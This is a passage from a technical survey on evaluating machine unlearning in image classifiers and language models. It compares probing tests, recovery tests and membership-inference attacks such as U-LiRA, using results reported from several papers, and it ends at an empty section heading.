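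Critics accept the need for a baseline but object to parts of this design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives a word like "love" the same label everywhere, although in real sentences it can be a noun or a verb. The best model for such a task only memorises each word's label, so the task is a poor stand-in for language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports 74.48% control accuracy for a probe that its other experiments had found to be highly selective. The paper therefore questions whether control accuracy measures the probe alone, since the features may encode the word's identity.

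The idea needs adapting for unlearned image classifiers. The same words appear in training and test data, so a probe can memorise a word's label and reuse it in testing, but test photographs are new. If an evaluator shuffles the labels of the training photographs, the probe's accuracy on the test photographs should therefore fall to about chance, whatever it has memorised. Testing on held-out photographs already prevents much of the problem. A shuffled-label control would be more useful for a study like Yong's, which scores the probe on images it was trained on.

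A control can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a language model's reasoning succeed in a patching test. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. To rule this out, the paper trains control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. The real probes did better than the control probes in all 50 comparisons.

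No control task can replace the retrained reference. Training the probe on shuffled labels measures what it can learn by itself, but even a perfectly selective probe may separate cats using features that the encoder learned from dogs. Measuring how much those features contribute requires an encoder trained without cats.

### The gap in vertical federated learning

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison as its main criterion. It studies vertical federated learning, in which several organisations hold different parts of the data about each example. Each organisation runs its own encoder and sends the features to a partner that holds the labels. The partner can inspect those features directly, so separability matters even if nobody publishes the model's weights.

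Yu and colleagues' probe predicts only whether an image belongs to the forgotten class. Guessing gives 50% when the two groups are equally large, so the probe's accuracy isn't comparable with that of a ten-class probe. They subtract the probe's accuracy on the retrained reference from its accuracy on the unlearned model and call the difference the forgetting gap. On six data sets with one class removed, probes on the reference scored between 54% and 83%, so they regard absolute scores as uninformative. They leave MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, out of the gap analysis because every method scored above 97% and the gaps were negligible.

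On a chest X-ray dataset that includes COVID-19 cases, boundary unlearning (the family that Boundary Shrink belongs to) reduced forget accuracy to 0%, but the probe still scored 94.7% on the unlearned model's features, compared with 79.2% on the reference model's. On CIFAR-10, the baseline ranged from 71.4% to 87.4% across the ten classes. The gap for boundary unlearning was positive in every class, from 2.3 to 9.1 points, which is much better evidence than a single average.

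When Yu and colleagues removed a random 5% or 10% of the data, linear probes trained to distinguish removed examples from retained ones scored close to 50% for every method, including retraining. Accuracy was at chance even for retain-only fine-tuning, which barely changed the features in their class-removal tests. A score of 50% therefore shows only that a linear probe can't detect membership in the forget set at that layer, and is no evidence that a method removed the examples' influence.

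### Damage, extra training and the sign of the gap

A negative gap may mean that unlearning removed features that the reference has. But general damage to the encoder can also cause a negative gap, because images of all classes then overlap and the probe separates none of them well, including the forgotten class.

In the experiments of Yu and colleagues, UNSIR had a gap of −13.3 points on CIFAR-10 and a retain accuracy of 23.3%, compared with 89.7% for the reference. Even a model with very low retain accuracy can have a gap near zero. A method designed for this federated setting came within 0.8 points of the reference on CIFAR-10 but had a retain accuracy of 24.1%. Running boundary unlearning for 20 passes instead of one shrank the gap from +4.4 points to +0.6, but retain accuracy fell from 79.2% to 21.8%.

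Damage doesn't always produce a negative gap. In experiments by Yong and colleagues, UNSIR's gap is +9.04, although the probe correctly classifies only 23.91% of the retained images. They call this destructive forgetting. The probe makes so many errors on the other classes that its 54% score on the forgotten class may partly result from assigning too many images to that class.

Probe accuracy on the retained classes helps distinguish general damage from selective removal. NegGrad+ had a gap of −10.26 for single CIFAR-10 classes, but the probe was slightly more accurate on its retained classes than on the reference's, 92.14% against 90.49%. Gradient ascent therefore more likely scattered the forgotten class in particular than damaged the features in general. Dehghani and colleagues plotted the features after NegGrad+ removed horses, and the horses were spread across several other clusters.

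A positive gap can also be misleading if the unlearned model has had more training than its reference. In the Swin-T experiments by Dehghani and colleagues, models unlearned by retain-only fine-tuning had an average gap of +14.9 points, but they were also 7.6 points more accurate than the references on the retained classes. Their encoders may separate the forgotten class better partly because they are better encoders overall, and the gap doesn't measure this improvement separately from what they learned from the deleted images.

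### Is separability itself a failure?

Gao and colleagues treat a class's separability as information that unlearning should have removed. They accept that the retrained reference also separates the class, and conclude that a method can do better than retraining. Their method replaces each weight vector in the head with the average features of its class and rebuilds the head after every pass, so unlearning can't succeed just by turning one weight vector away from those features. When they combined it with UNSIR on CIFAR-10, probe accuracy on the forgotten class fell to 31.16%, 46 points below the reference, while the model still labelled 91.79% of the retained classes' images correctly. The gap can therefore be strongly negative without much general damage to the model.

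The proposal works less reliably than they suggest. They write that the combined methods consistently score below the retrained reference, but with random relabelling and SalUn the probe still reached about 85% accuracy for single CIFAR-10 classes. Those two models' own classification heads also correctly labelled about 80% of the class they were meant to forget, so the models hadn't forgotten it by that measure either.

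Yu and colleagues count separability as a failure only when it exceeds that of the retrained reference. Dehghani and colleagues apply a similar standard to their recovery test, which uses no real images. They report how easily a class can be recovered, but treat the result as evidence that the model retains something from earlier training on the class only when recovery is easier than in the matched reference.

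The second standard suits influence removal, where the goal is to match the retrained reference. A score far below the reference isn't better here, because the encoder then handles cats in a way that no model trained without them would.

Gao's standard makes more sense for concept removal, as in the example of the poachers and the rare bird, but a probe trained on the full data set exaggerates the danger. Anyone with 5,000 labelled images of the class and 45,000 of the others could train a new network from scratch, as the original model's developers did, and reach about 94%. The encoder helps a poacher only if it gives a good detector with far fewer labelled images or much less computation than training from scratch. A probe for this goal should therefore train on the few dozen pictures a poacher might have.

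## Do different probes give different answers?

On CIFAR-10, SCRUB appears to leave either slightly less or clearly more of a removed class than retraining does, depending on the probe. Gao and colleagues tested the same encoders with a linear probe and with a nearest-mean rule, which gives each test image the label of the class whose average feature vector is closest. SCRUB's accuracy on the forgotten class was 2.56 points below the retrained reference with the linear probe, but 8.24 points above it with the nearest-mean rule (55.30% against 47.06%). NegGrad+ was 10.26 points below the reference with the linear probe and 4.94 points above it with the nearest-mean rule.

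The first row of the table gives the reference's nearest-mean accuracy on one removed class. The other rows give the difference from that accuracy in percentage points, calculated from Gao's published averages.

| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference (accuracy) | 47.06% | 70.40% | 71.20% |
| Original model | +46.93 | +4.60 | −11.20 |
| SalUn | +46.64 | +15.20 | −2.40 |
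| Retain-only fine-tuning | +42.57 | +2.80 | −13.60 |
| Random relabelling | +33.19 | +16.80 | −2.00 |
| UNSIR | +15.66 | +0.60 | −12.00 |
| SCRUB | +8.24 | +2.00 | −10.80 |
| NegGrad+ | +4.94 | −29.00 | −33.60 |
| SVD | −12.52 | −5.60 | −11.20 |

For the seven unlearning methods, 14 of these 21 gaps have the opposite sign from the linear-probe gap in the same experiment. On Tiny-ImageNet, all seven methods are above the reference on the linear probe and below it on nearest means. Those figures come from only five classes with 50 test images each. The original model is also below the reference there, so nearest means can't reveal failed unlearning in that setting. (SVD's Tiny-ImageNet row may contain a copying error. Its nearest-mean accuracies match the original model's to two decimal places in every column, although its linear-probe accuracies don't.)

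### Separable is not the same as clustered

The squared distance from an image's features φ(x) to the mean μ_k of class k is

‖φ(x) − μ_k‖² = ‖φ(x)‖² − 2 μ_k · φ(x) + ‖μ_k‖².

The first term is the same for every class, so the nearest mean belongs to the class with the highest value of μ_k · φ(x) − ‖μ_k‖²/2. The nearest-mean rule is therefore also a linear head, but the class means determine its weights, whereas training can set a linear probe's weights to any values that reduce its training loss.

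Suppose an encoder has two features. The first is always 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The second is spread evenly from −8 to 12 for cats and from −12 to 8 for dogs. A linear probe can label every animal correctly using only the first feature. A nearest-mean rule assigns each animal to the class whose mean is closer. The class means are (1, 2) for cats and (−1, −2) for dogs, so the rule mislabels any cat whose second feature is below −0.5, which is 37.5% of them.

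A retrained reference may resemble this encoder. It was not trained to group cats, so they can be separable without forming a tight group. That would explain why the reference scores 77.35% on the linear probe but only 47.06% on nearest means. An unlearned model starts from an encoder that did learn to group cats, so a positive nearest-mean gap is evidence that the class is still more tightly grouped than it would be after retraining. A negative gap suggests looser grouping, but a linear probe may still separate the class.

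On this reading, SCRUB's two results on CIFAR-10 are compatible because the class is about as separable as in the reference but somewhat more compact. The evidence is moderate. SCRUB's nearest-mean accuracy has a standard deviation of 10.92 points across the ten classes, so individual classes could easily show the opposite result.

The linear probe can score lower than nearest means on a single class, even though it is more flexible. On Tiny-ImageNet, the reference's accuracy on the removed class is 46.40% with the linear probe and 71.20% with nearest means. Probe training minimises the average loss over all 200 classes, so it can leave one class with a higher loss if that lowers the average. On the retained classes, accuracy is higher with the linear probe, at 65.90% compared with 63.57% for nearest means.

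### What the evaluator supplies

Some tests give the evaluator thousands of labelled images of the forgotten class, and others give none. The table lists what each test needs before scoring. Scoring always requires labelled images of the class, to measure whether recovery worked.

| Test | Images of the forgotten class | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe or nearest means | Usually thousands, with labels | Labelled retained images |
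| Prototype recovery | About five, with labels | Retained class means or the released head |
| Feature map | Possibly some, without labels | The original model |
| Head retraining on retained data | None | Labelled retained images |
| Source-free relearning | None | The identity of the forgotten class |

A probe's result can come entirely from information the evaluator supplies. In *OPC*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2025) tried to reconstruct forgotten photographs from unlearned models. For each photograph, they computed the gradient of the model's loss on it and searched for an image with a similar gradient. This worked on almost every model, including the retrained reference, which had never trained on the photographs. The gradient contained enough information to rebuild the photograph, so a successful reconstruction was not evidence that the model had retained it.

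### Recovery from five images

Prototype recovery uses the nearest-mean idea with very few labels. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) averaged the features of five images from the forgotten class, then classified other images of the class by the nearest average. They repeated this with five different draws. The table shows their results for ten classes and three random seeds, alongside linear-probe accuracy on the forgotten class. For the "early layers only" row, they trained on random labels, as SalUn does, but froze the network's last block and head.

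| Model | CIFAR-10, five images | CIFAR-10, linear probe | CIFAR-100, five images | CIFAR-100, linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.3% | not given | 67.9% | not given |
| SalUn | 93.2% | 98.0% | 25.5% | 92.5% |
| Early layers only | 92.1% | 96.8% | 59.0% | 92.2% |
| Retrained reference | 41.5% | 91.8% | 25.5% | 87.4% |
| Untrained network | 25.5% | not given | 22.4% | not given |

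The untrained network serves as a floor. It recovers a quarter of the images on CIFAR-10 because even random weights turn similar colours and textures into similar features. SalUn's 93.2% is far above both this floor and the reference.

On CIFAR-100, SalUn's prototype score equals the reference's, but its linear-probe accuracy is 5.1 points higher. The model trained only in its early layers also stopped predicting the class, yet kept a prototype score of 59.0%. Habbati and colleagues conclude that changing the late layers can make features score like a retrained model's on a prototype test without making the class less separable. An evaluator who ran only that test could therefore pass a model that had lost very little information about the class.

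Habbati and colleagues trained the original models for 182 passes and the references for only 40, so part of the linear-probe gap may come from the original models having better general features. The CIFAR-100 prototype scores are also noisy, sometimes differing by 20 to 44 points between seeds for the same class.

A high prototype score means that someone with five labelled images can recover the class, which matters for concept removal. For influence removal, only the excess over the retrained reference's score matters. A low score doesn't rule out recovery with more labels.

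### Measuring the clusters directly

The silhouette coefficient measures clustering without training a classifier. For each image, the evaluator computes the average distance a to other images of its class and the average distance b to the nearest other class. The coefficient is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

which ranges from −1 to 1. An image with a = 0.2 and b = 0.5 scores 0.6, so it lies well inside its own cluster. A score near zero means that the image is about equally close to another class.

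Habbati and colleagues measured an average silhouette of 0.62 for forgotten CIFAR-10 classes after SalUn, within the original models' range of roughly 0.6 to 0.7. The retrained reference scored −0.09. A high silhouette after unlearning is good evidence that the class survives as a compact group. However, a linear probe on the reference's features still correctly labelled 91.8% of the class, so a silhouette near zero is weak evidence of removal.

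### Retraining the head without the forgotten class

One recovery test freezes the encoder and trains the head again on retained images only. The forgotten class should stay at 0%, whatever the encoder contains, because this training lowers the class's weights as well as its bias. For a retained image x, a gradient step with learning rate η changes the weight vector as follows:

w_k ← w_k − η p_k φ(x),

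where p_k is the probability that the model assigns to the forgotten class. ResNet-18's final features are never negative, because they are averages of ReLU outputs. Apart from the effect of weight decay, every step can therefore only lower the forgotten class's score, for any image.

The test also returns 0% for an untouched encoder, as in Gao's head-only fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. It therefore can't distinguish a model that has forgotten nothing from one that has forgotten everything. Habbati and colleagues include it as a weaker attack and state that they expect 0%.

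A positive result would be surprising, so the evaluator should first check whether images of the forgotten class were accidentally included in the training data, or whether the training was too short to change a head that still recognised the class.

The test becomes informative when the new head is trained with forget labels. *FG-OrIU* (2026), which proposes a method for handling repeated deletion requests, freezes each unlearned encoder and trains a new head on the full training set. Models unlearned with existing methods regained 15% to 70% of their original performance on the removed classes. For comparison, the paper also tests a trivial method that sets the head's weights for those classes to zero, and performance is easily recovered. But training a new head on a frozen encoder is essentially linear probing, so the results need a retrained baseline before they count as evidence of leftover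 influence.

### Mapping the features back

Jung and colleagues tested whether a single linear map can undo unlearning. Let φ₀ be the original encoder and φ_u the unlearned one. They find the matrix A that minimises

Σ ‖φ₀(x) − A φ_u(x)‖²

over a set of calibration images, then pass A φ_u(x) to the original head. Fitting the map took about six seconds.

The paper's August 2026 revision, *One-Point Contraction*, covers 14 unlearning methods on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Its introduction reports recovered forget accuracy within 5–15% of the original model's, although its abstract says "within a few percent". Jung and colleagues conclude that current methods hide the information behind an invertible linear distortion.

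That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. If the original head has weights W₀ and biases b₀, the recovered scores are W₀ A φ_u(x) + b₀, which is another linear head on the unlearned features. Successful recovery therefore shows that the class is linearly separable in those features, which is often true of a retrained reference as well. In the 2025 version, the reference also regained some accuracy, though less than most unlearned models did.

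The choice of calibration images also matters. Jung and colleagues keep them separate from the forget set, but the validation set they used in 2025 probably included other images of the removed classes. The original encoder's features for these images reveal their class, so they can supply the labels indirectly. Recovery would be more convincing if the map were fitted only on retained classes.

The test suits an attacker who has kept a copy of the original model, though that attacker could use the copy instead. In an audit, a positive result shows that the encoder separates more than the head's usual outputs indicate. A negative result shows that no linear map fitted on those images restores the old predictions.

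A negative result can also come from a method that treats the forget data abnormally. Jung's own method, OPC, resists the feature map, but it shrinks both the model's scores and its features for forget images towards zero. When the forget set was a random 10% of SVHN, OPC labelled 7.5% of the forgotten images correctly. The retrained reference labelled 92.9% correctly, so OPC overshoots by a large margin if the goal is to remove the images' influence.

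### Recovery from the released model alone

Dehghani and colleagues designed a recovery test that builds its training data without any images. On CIFAR-10 it works in four steps:

1. The evaluator draws random feature vectors from a normal distribution and lets the released head label them, until each retained class has 500,000.
2. For each class, the 500 vectors with the highest confidence keep their labels.
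3. The 500 with the lowest confidence receive the forgotten class's label.
4. The evaluator trains only the head on these 9,000 vectors and tests it on real images.

The method relies on unlearned models often being unsure about images of the removed class. In models unlearned by bad teaching, the average confidence was 0.261 for forgotten images labelled as a retained class and 0.963 for correctly labelled retained images. The relabelled vectors don't have to resemble real features closely. Dehghani and colleagues prove that one gradient step on them raises the forgotten class's average advantage over a retained class if

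μ_S · μ_F + r > 0,

where μ_S is the mean of the relabelled vectors, μ_F is the mean of the real forgotten-class features, and r is a correction term. This covers a single step, and the first term alone predicts the final outcome poorly. It was negative for all ten retrained references, yet their average accuracy on the missing class rose from 0% to 32.72%.

A model that never trained on cats can thus "recover" a third of them without any cat images. Dehghani and colleagues therefore subtract the reference's result. Their recovery score is the harmonic mean of the gain in forget accuracy and one minus the loss in retain accuracy, so a head that labels everything "cat" scores badly. They also say that a failed recovery doesn't prove complete erasure.

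Dehghani and colleagues also tested the same CIFAR-10 models with a linear probe and with an attack by Ha, Park and Yoon that uses five real images to rebuild the forgotten class's weights in the released head. The first row gives the reference's average accuracy on the forgotten class, and the other rows give gaps in percentage points.

| Model | Linear probe | Five-image attack | Source-free test |
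|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained reference (accuracy) | 79.86% | 10.51% | 32.72% |
| Retain-only fine-tuning | +12.74 | −5.75 | −0.74 |
| NegGrad | +6.16 | +14.44 | +24.04 |
| NegGrad+ | +1.98 | −8.71 | −9.65 |

The linear probe detected more remaining information after fine-tuning than after NegGrad, while the other two tests gave the opposite order. All three results can be correct, because a new head trained on thousands of labels can find a boundary that a small repair to the existing head doesn't reach. Averaging the three columns would be a mistake because they measure what different people could recover, from an auditor with the full data set to a stranger with only the released file.

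The result is much clearer for bad teaching, where the source-free test raised average accuracy on the forgotten class to 96.24%, more than 63 percentage points above the reference.

Small changes to the source-free test can make it miss information about the forgotten class that the model still retains. In one experiment, the test recovered 88.20% of the forgotten class when negative numbers in the random vectors were replaced with zero, but only 0.10% when all numbers were replaced with their absolute values. Both changes remove the negative numbers, but only the first leaves about half of the entries at zero, as a ReLU does.

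The measure of confidence also affects the recovery score. For SCRUB with dogs removed, Dehghani and colleagues got a score of 0.52 when they selected vectors by the head's highest probability, 0.10 when they used entropy, and 0.00 when they used an energy score.

The test is also less reliable when a developer removes several classes, because the evaluator has to guess which uncertain vectors belong to which class. One method, DELETE, scored 0 after removing five CIFAR-100 classes and 0.28 after removing ten. Dehghani and colleagues warn against reading this increase as weaker forgetting. They also use a held-out validation set to decide when to stop training the head. If that set contains real images, the procedure isn't entirely source-free.

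### Features that should have stayed

All these tests check whether a forgotten class is too easy to recover. An encoder can also lose features that retraining would have kept. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) compares the features of unlearned and retrained models in both directions, and finds that missing features are associated with lower accuracy on new tasks, such as recognising flowers and pet breeds. Adding the missing features back closed most of the gap to the retrained model, while adding random features did not.

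For SalUn, restoring missing features improved performance on new tasks, and removing features absent from the retrained model as well brought its relearning behaviour closer to that model's. An encoder can therefore retain features it should have forgotten and also lose useful ones. A low score on a forgotten-class probe can't reveal this loss, and the loss may even lower the score, which would look like better forgetting.

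### Choices to make before testing

There are enough defensible tests that an evaluator who runs several and reports one can reach almost any verdict on a borderline method. Someone who wants SCRUB to pass on CIFAR-10 could choose the linear probe, and a competitor could choose nearest means to make it fail. The evaluator should fix the following choices before looking at the results and apply them to the reference too.

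A probe's answer can depend on which layer it tests. Habbati and colleagues found that SalUn changed mainly the last of ResNet-18's four blocks, so a probe on an earlier block would test features nearly identical to the original model's. It might find the forgotten class easily, but early layers also learn general shapes and textures that a retrained model would share. The result is therefore meaningful only when compared with a probe on the same layer of the retrained reference model.

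**Feature dimension.** ResNet-18 ends with 512 features and ResNet-50 with 2,048. More features make it easier to separate a small set of images by chance. With 512 features, a linear probe can normally fit any assignment of two labels to 513 training images, even a random one. Accuracy therefore must be measured on held-out images, and scores from encoders with different numbers of features aren't directly comparable.

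The training budget includes the number of passes for the probe and for each encoder. Unequal budgets, as in Habbati's experiments, can complicate an otherwise careful comparison.

A test that uses five labeled images represents a very different attacker from one that uses 5,000. Even tests that use the same number can give different results. The five-image attack in Dehghani's experiments recovered 10.51% of the removed class from retrained CIFAR-10 models, while Habbati's five-image test recovered 41.5%. The two tests used different models and different procedures. The attack inserts the new weights into an existing head, whereas Habbati and colleagues compare distances to class averages.

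Failing to find a significant difference isn't evidence that two models are the same, especially with noisy scores. Habbati and colleagues set 5 points in advance as the smallest difference that matters, based on the variation between seeds. They call two results equivalent only if one one-sided test rejects a true difference of −5 points or lower and another rejects a true difference of +5 points or higher.

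Habbati and colleagues used this procedure to check whether SalUn's choice of weights matters. On CIFAR-10, replacing its chosen weights with the same number of randomly chosen ones changed prototype recovery by 0.6 points, and the results were equivalent. On CIFAR-100, the difference was only 1.2 points, but the classes varied so much that the test couldn't establish equivalence. They estimate that they would have needed about 40 classes instead of ten.

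### Probes for language models

Unlike an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a language model produces free text, so a probe first needs a way to turn remaining knowledge into an answer. One option is to train a small classifier on the model's hidden states, the internal vectors it computes while processing text, to pick the correct answer to a multiple-choice question.

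A multiple-choice probe can detect only what distinguishes the listed options. Suppose a developer removes a novel from a model, and the hidden states still contain much of the plot but no longer the name of the narrator's sister. A probe choosing her name from four options would score the 25% expected from guessing, even though most of the story remained. A generative probe learns to write out text from the hidden states, so it can reveal content that the options leave out. In a September 2026 study of hidden states, researchers trained a generative probe and argued that multiple-choice probes can miss what remains.

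A generative probe also needs a strict control, because a network that can write fluent text may guess a familiar plot or learn facts during its own training. The evaluator should train the same probe on a model that never had access to the novel, and count only what the probe recovers from the unlearned model but not from this control. If the probe writes nothing useful, the information may be gone, or the probe may have had too little capacity or training to extract it.

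The wording of the questions can affect the result even when the evaluator has no access to the model's hidden states. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers reported that unlearned language models had benchmark scores of 0.919 to 0.999, yet much of the removed knowledge could be recovered by changing the questions.

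## What do membership-inference attacks measure, and how are they misread?

Someone who has asked a company to delete their photograph may want to know whether an outsider can tell that it was once in the training data. This is a narrower question than whether the model can still recognise a class or recall a fact, which is what a probe tests. An evaluator can try to find out with a membership-inference attack, which needs only the model's outputs. If a strong attack can't distinguish deleted photographs from ones the model never saw, that is good evidence that the outputs don't reveal that the deleted ones were used in training. A weak attack may fail even when the outputs do reveal this.

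### One rule for every example

Models usually have a lower loss on their training images, so the simple attack uses losses alone to separate forgotten from unseen images. The evaluator fits a logistic regression to the losses of half the images and tests it on the other half. Grimes, Abidi and colleagues found in *Gone but Not Forgotten* that this is the most common attack in the unlearning literature.

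Kurmanji and colleagues ran a membership-inference attack on ResNet-18 models after removing one CIFAR-10 class. The attack was right 71.10% of the time on the original model, 49.33% on the retrained reference and 52.20% on the model unlearned with SCRUB. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so SCRUB looks almost as good as retraining.

But the logistic regression applies the same cut-off to every image, even though some are much harder to classify than others. A model that never trained on a clear photograph of a frog may still label it with 95% confidence, but label an oddly lit one with only 60%. The attack would treat a confidence of 80% the same way for both photographs, although it is suspiciously low for the first and suspiciously high for the second.

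### A separate test for each example

In 2022 Carlini and colleagues published LiRA, a likelihood-ratio attack that builds a separate test for each example. Kurmanji and colleagues first adapted it to unlearning. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations*, then developed the version called U-LiRA. For a single image it works as follows:

1. The evaluator trains many models on data that include the image, then makes each one unlearn it.
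2. The evaluator also prepares many models that never trained on the image. Together, the two groups are the shadow models.
3. Each shadow model gives a probability p for the image's correct label. The evaluator converts it to log(p/(1 − p)), which spreads out the values close to 0 and 1.
4. The evaluator fits one normal distribution to the outputs of each group.
5. The model under attack then processes the image, and the evaluator checks which of the two distributions fits its output better.

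If o is that output, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = N(o; μ_u, σ_u²) / N(o; μ_n, σ_n²),

where N is the height of the normal curve at o, u stands for "unlearned" and n for "never seen". The probability that the image was once in the training data is Λ/(1 + Λ).

Suppose the outputs for one photograph have a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with a mean of 2 if the model unlearned it and 1 if the model never saw it. These means correspond to confidences of about 88% and 73%. The model under attack gives 2.2, which is 0.2 from the first mean and 1.2 from the second. The ratio is

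Λ = e^(1.2²/2 − 0.2²/2) = e^0.7 ≈ 2.0,

so the probability of past membership is 2.0/3.0, or about 0.67. Over many models, an attacker who guesses "unlearned" whenever the output exceeds 1.5 would be right 69% of the time.

The figure of 0.67 assumes that, before the attack, the photograph had a 50% chance of being in the forget set. If an attacker has a hundred candidate photographs and the company deleted only one of them, the same output for a photograph raises the probability that it was the deleted one from 1% to only about 2%.

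The attack also assumes an attacker who knows the training procedure and the unlearning method and has data to train the shadow models. Hayes and colleagues accept that few real attackers would meet these conditions. They argue that privacy is about the worst case, and that developers of unlearning methods rarely say which attacker they have in mind.

### How two errors cancel in an average

An unlearning method can forget some images too little and others too much. In the next example, the forget set and the test images are each split evenly between these two kinds, and all outputs again have a standard deviation of 1.

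| Kind of photograph | Mean output if never seen | Mean output after unlearning | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 3 | 1 | Forgotten too much |
| Odd | 1 | 3 | Forgotten too little |

Among both the forgotten and the unseen photographs, half have outputs around 1 and half around 3. The two groups have identical outputs overall, so no single rule based on the output alone can tell them apart with more than 50% accuracy. U-LiRA compares each photograph's output with that photograph's own forgotten and unseen distributions, and is right 84% of the time for both kinds. The simple attack would make the unlearning look perfect, although the method didn't unlearn any of the photographs correctly.

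*Attribute-to-Delete* (Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues, 2024) explains such mixtures as a problem of missing targets. Gradient ascent should stop when the loss on each deleted example reaches the level that a retrained model would have, but the developer doesn't know that level, and it differs from example to example. The examples also change at different speeds, so stopping the whole run at one moment leaves some below their target and others above it.

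### The experiment by Hayes and colleagues

The case against simple attacks comes mainly from Hayes and colleagues. They trained 256 ResNet-18 models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, so each image was in the training set of about half the models. They then applied each unlearning method they tested to every model 40 times, each time with a different forget set of 200 random dog images. This produced 10,240 unlearned models per method, and they used half as shadow models and half as targets. The comparison images were dog images that the target model had not been trained on.

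Before any unlearning, both attacks were right more than 78% of the time. After unlearning with SCRUB, or with SPARSITY (which fine-tunes on retained data while pushing weights towards zero), the simple attack's accuracy fell below 55%. U-LiRA's advantage over guessing was two to three times as large, so if the simple attack scored 54%, U-LiRA would score between 58% and 62%. Both methods therefore partly protected the deleted images, but less than the simple attack suggested.

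If anything, the comparison favoured the simple attack, which was trained on labelled outputs of the model under attack, while U-LiRA had only the shadow models. However, the models reached only 73% test accuracy, partly because Hayes and colleagues trained them without data augmentation. Models trained this way tend to overfit, so the effects may differ in size in better models.

The averages also hid large differences between images. With every method, some of the 5,000 dogs were easier to identify after unlearning than before. The result for a single image could also change with the order of the training batches. For one dog whose two distributions were well separated, Hayes and colleagues built 100 unlearned models that differed only in that order, and the attack failed to identify the dog as a former training image on ten of them. A single released model is therefore a poor basis for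 judging how well a method protects a particular person.

They found a wider gap on the language model PaLM 2. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 ordinary prompts and answers, plus 300 containing random strings, invented personal details or false statements. They then had the model unlearn one of these three groups. U-LiRA stayed at 80% or above throughout unlearning for the personal details and the false statements. This experiment used only ten shadow models of each kind, so the figures are rough.

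An unlearning method can run for too long. The random strings were hardest to identify after two passes of unlearning. After ten passes, one method's models were as easy to attack as before unlearning, because their losses on these strings had become abnormally high.

Hayes and colleagues also tried to build an unlearning method that would withstand U-LiRA. It stopped training on each string once the model's log-probability for that string fell to the average for models never trained on it. U-LiRA was still right more than 75% of the time. The log-probabilities of many strings kept falling after the method stopped training on them, probably because the model was learning to assign a high loss to any random string.

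A low U-LiRA score doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded either, because the attack assumes normal distributions and unlearning can produce outputs that aren't normally distributed. In one artificial example, the unlearned outputs formed two separate peaks but had almost the same overall mean and variance as the unseen outputs. U-LiRA was correct about 58% of the time, while a version that made no assumption about the distribution's shape was correct nearly 80% of the time.

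### Do cheap attacks still rank methods correctly?

One practical reason to use the simple attack is that U-LiRA takes a great deal of computation. Another is that both attacks rank unlearning methods similarly, as Hayes and colleagues observed. Dine, Furon and Faure (2025) rely on this observation in *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients*. They consider a simple attack sufficient because they only want to know whether each of their proposed additions improves the existing method.

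That is reasonable when the differences are large and the evaluator averages over many models. But even the top method in a correct ranking may protect data poorly, so a company that promises deletion needs more than a ranking. Grimes and colleagues report preliminary results in which methods that withstood the simple attack didn't necessarily withstand stronger ones. The ranking can also be wrong where errors cancel. For instance, the method in the example with clear and odd photographs would tie with full retraining at 50%.

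Hayes and colleagues also averaged each method's score over 5,120 target models. Many papers use only a few random seeds, so their rankings will be less stable.

Some attacks need less compute but still treat each example separately. Grimes and colleagues recommend a version of LiRA that needs no new shadow models for each query. Gu, He and Chen (2025), in *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models*, train one model with the image being tested and one without it, then estimate the two distributions from 100 altered copies of the image, such as flipped and rotated ones. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, this took 0.53 GPU hours per image instead of 4.76, with almost the same attack performance. But variation between copies of an image isn't the same as variation between training runs, so the performance may not match for every unlearning method.

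### Why a lower score isn't always better

Papers use "membership inference" for two different scores. One is an attacker's accuracy at telling forgotten examples from unseen ones. The ideal accuracy is 50%, and 30% is as bad as 70% because the attacker can reverse every guess.

For the second score, the evaluator trains a classifier to distinguish retained images from test images, then reports the share of the forget set that it labels as training data. If the goal is to match retraining, the best score is the one a retrained model would get, not the lowest possible, although Dine and colleagues say of their version of this score, "The lower, the better." Suppose the classifier mistakes 30% of ordinary test images for training data. To a model retrained without a random forget set, the deleted images are like test images, so the classifier should label about 30% of them as training data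 too. A model that scores 5% responds differently to the deleted images than to images it never saw.

In their CIFAR-10 class-removal experiments, Yong and colleagues also mark lower attack scores as better. They don't describe how they built the attack, but values as low as 4.2% suggest that the score is a share of the second kind. The table adds each model's distance from the retrained reference in percentage points.

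| Model | Attack score | Difference from reference | Accuracy on retained classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.1% | +54.8 | 98.35% |
| Retrained reference | 26.3% | 0 | 98.74% |
| SCRUB | 40.2% | +13.9 | 98.98% |
| Boundary Shrink | 22.1% | −4.2 | 84.27% |
| UNSIR | 20.1% | −6.2 | 27.55% |
| POUR-D | 11.0% | −15.3 | 96.90% |
| POUR-P | 10.8% | −15.5 | 98.36% |
| SSD | 4.9% | −21.4 | 97.39% |
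| Amnesiac unlearning | 4.2% | −22.1 | 97.87% |

Amnesiac unlearning ranks first and SSD second if lower scores are better, but the two rank last if the aim is to match the retrained reference, because both score more than 20 points below it. Their low scores also don't show that the encoder has forgotten the class. In the linear-probe test by the same team, both encoders separated the class far better than the retrained reference did.

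Distance from the reference score isn't enough to judge a method by, either. UNSIR and Boundary Shrink come closest, but UNSIR ruined the model and Boundary Shrink damaged it. The reference score also comes from a single retrained model, and Yong and colleagues don't report how much it varies between retraining runs, so a gap of 4 points may not be real, though one of more than 20 probably is.

### How overshooting exposes deleted data

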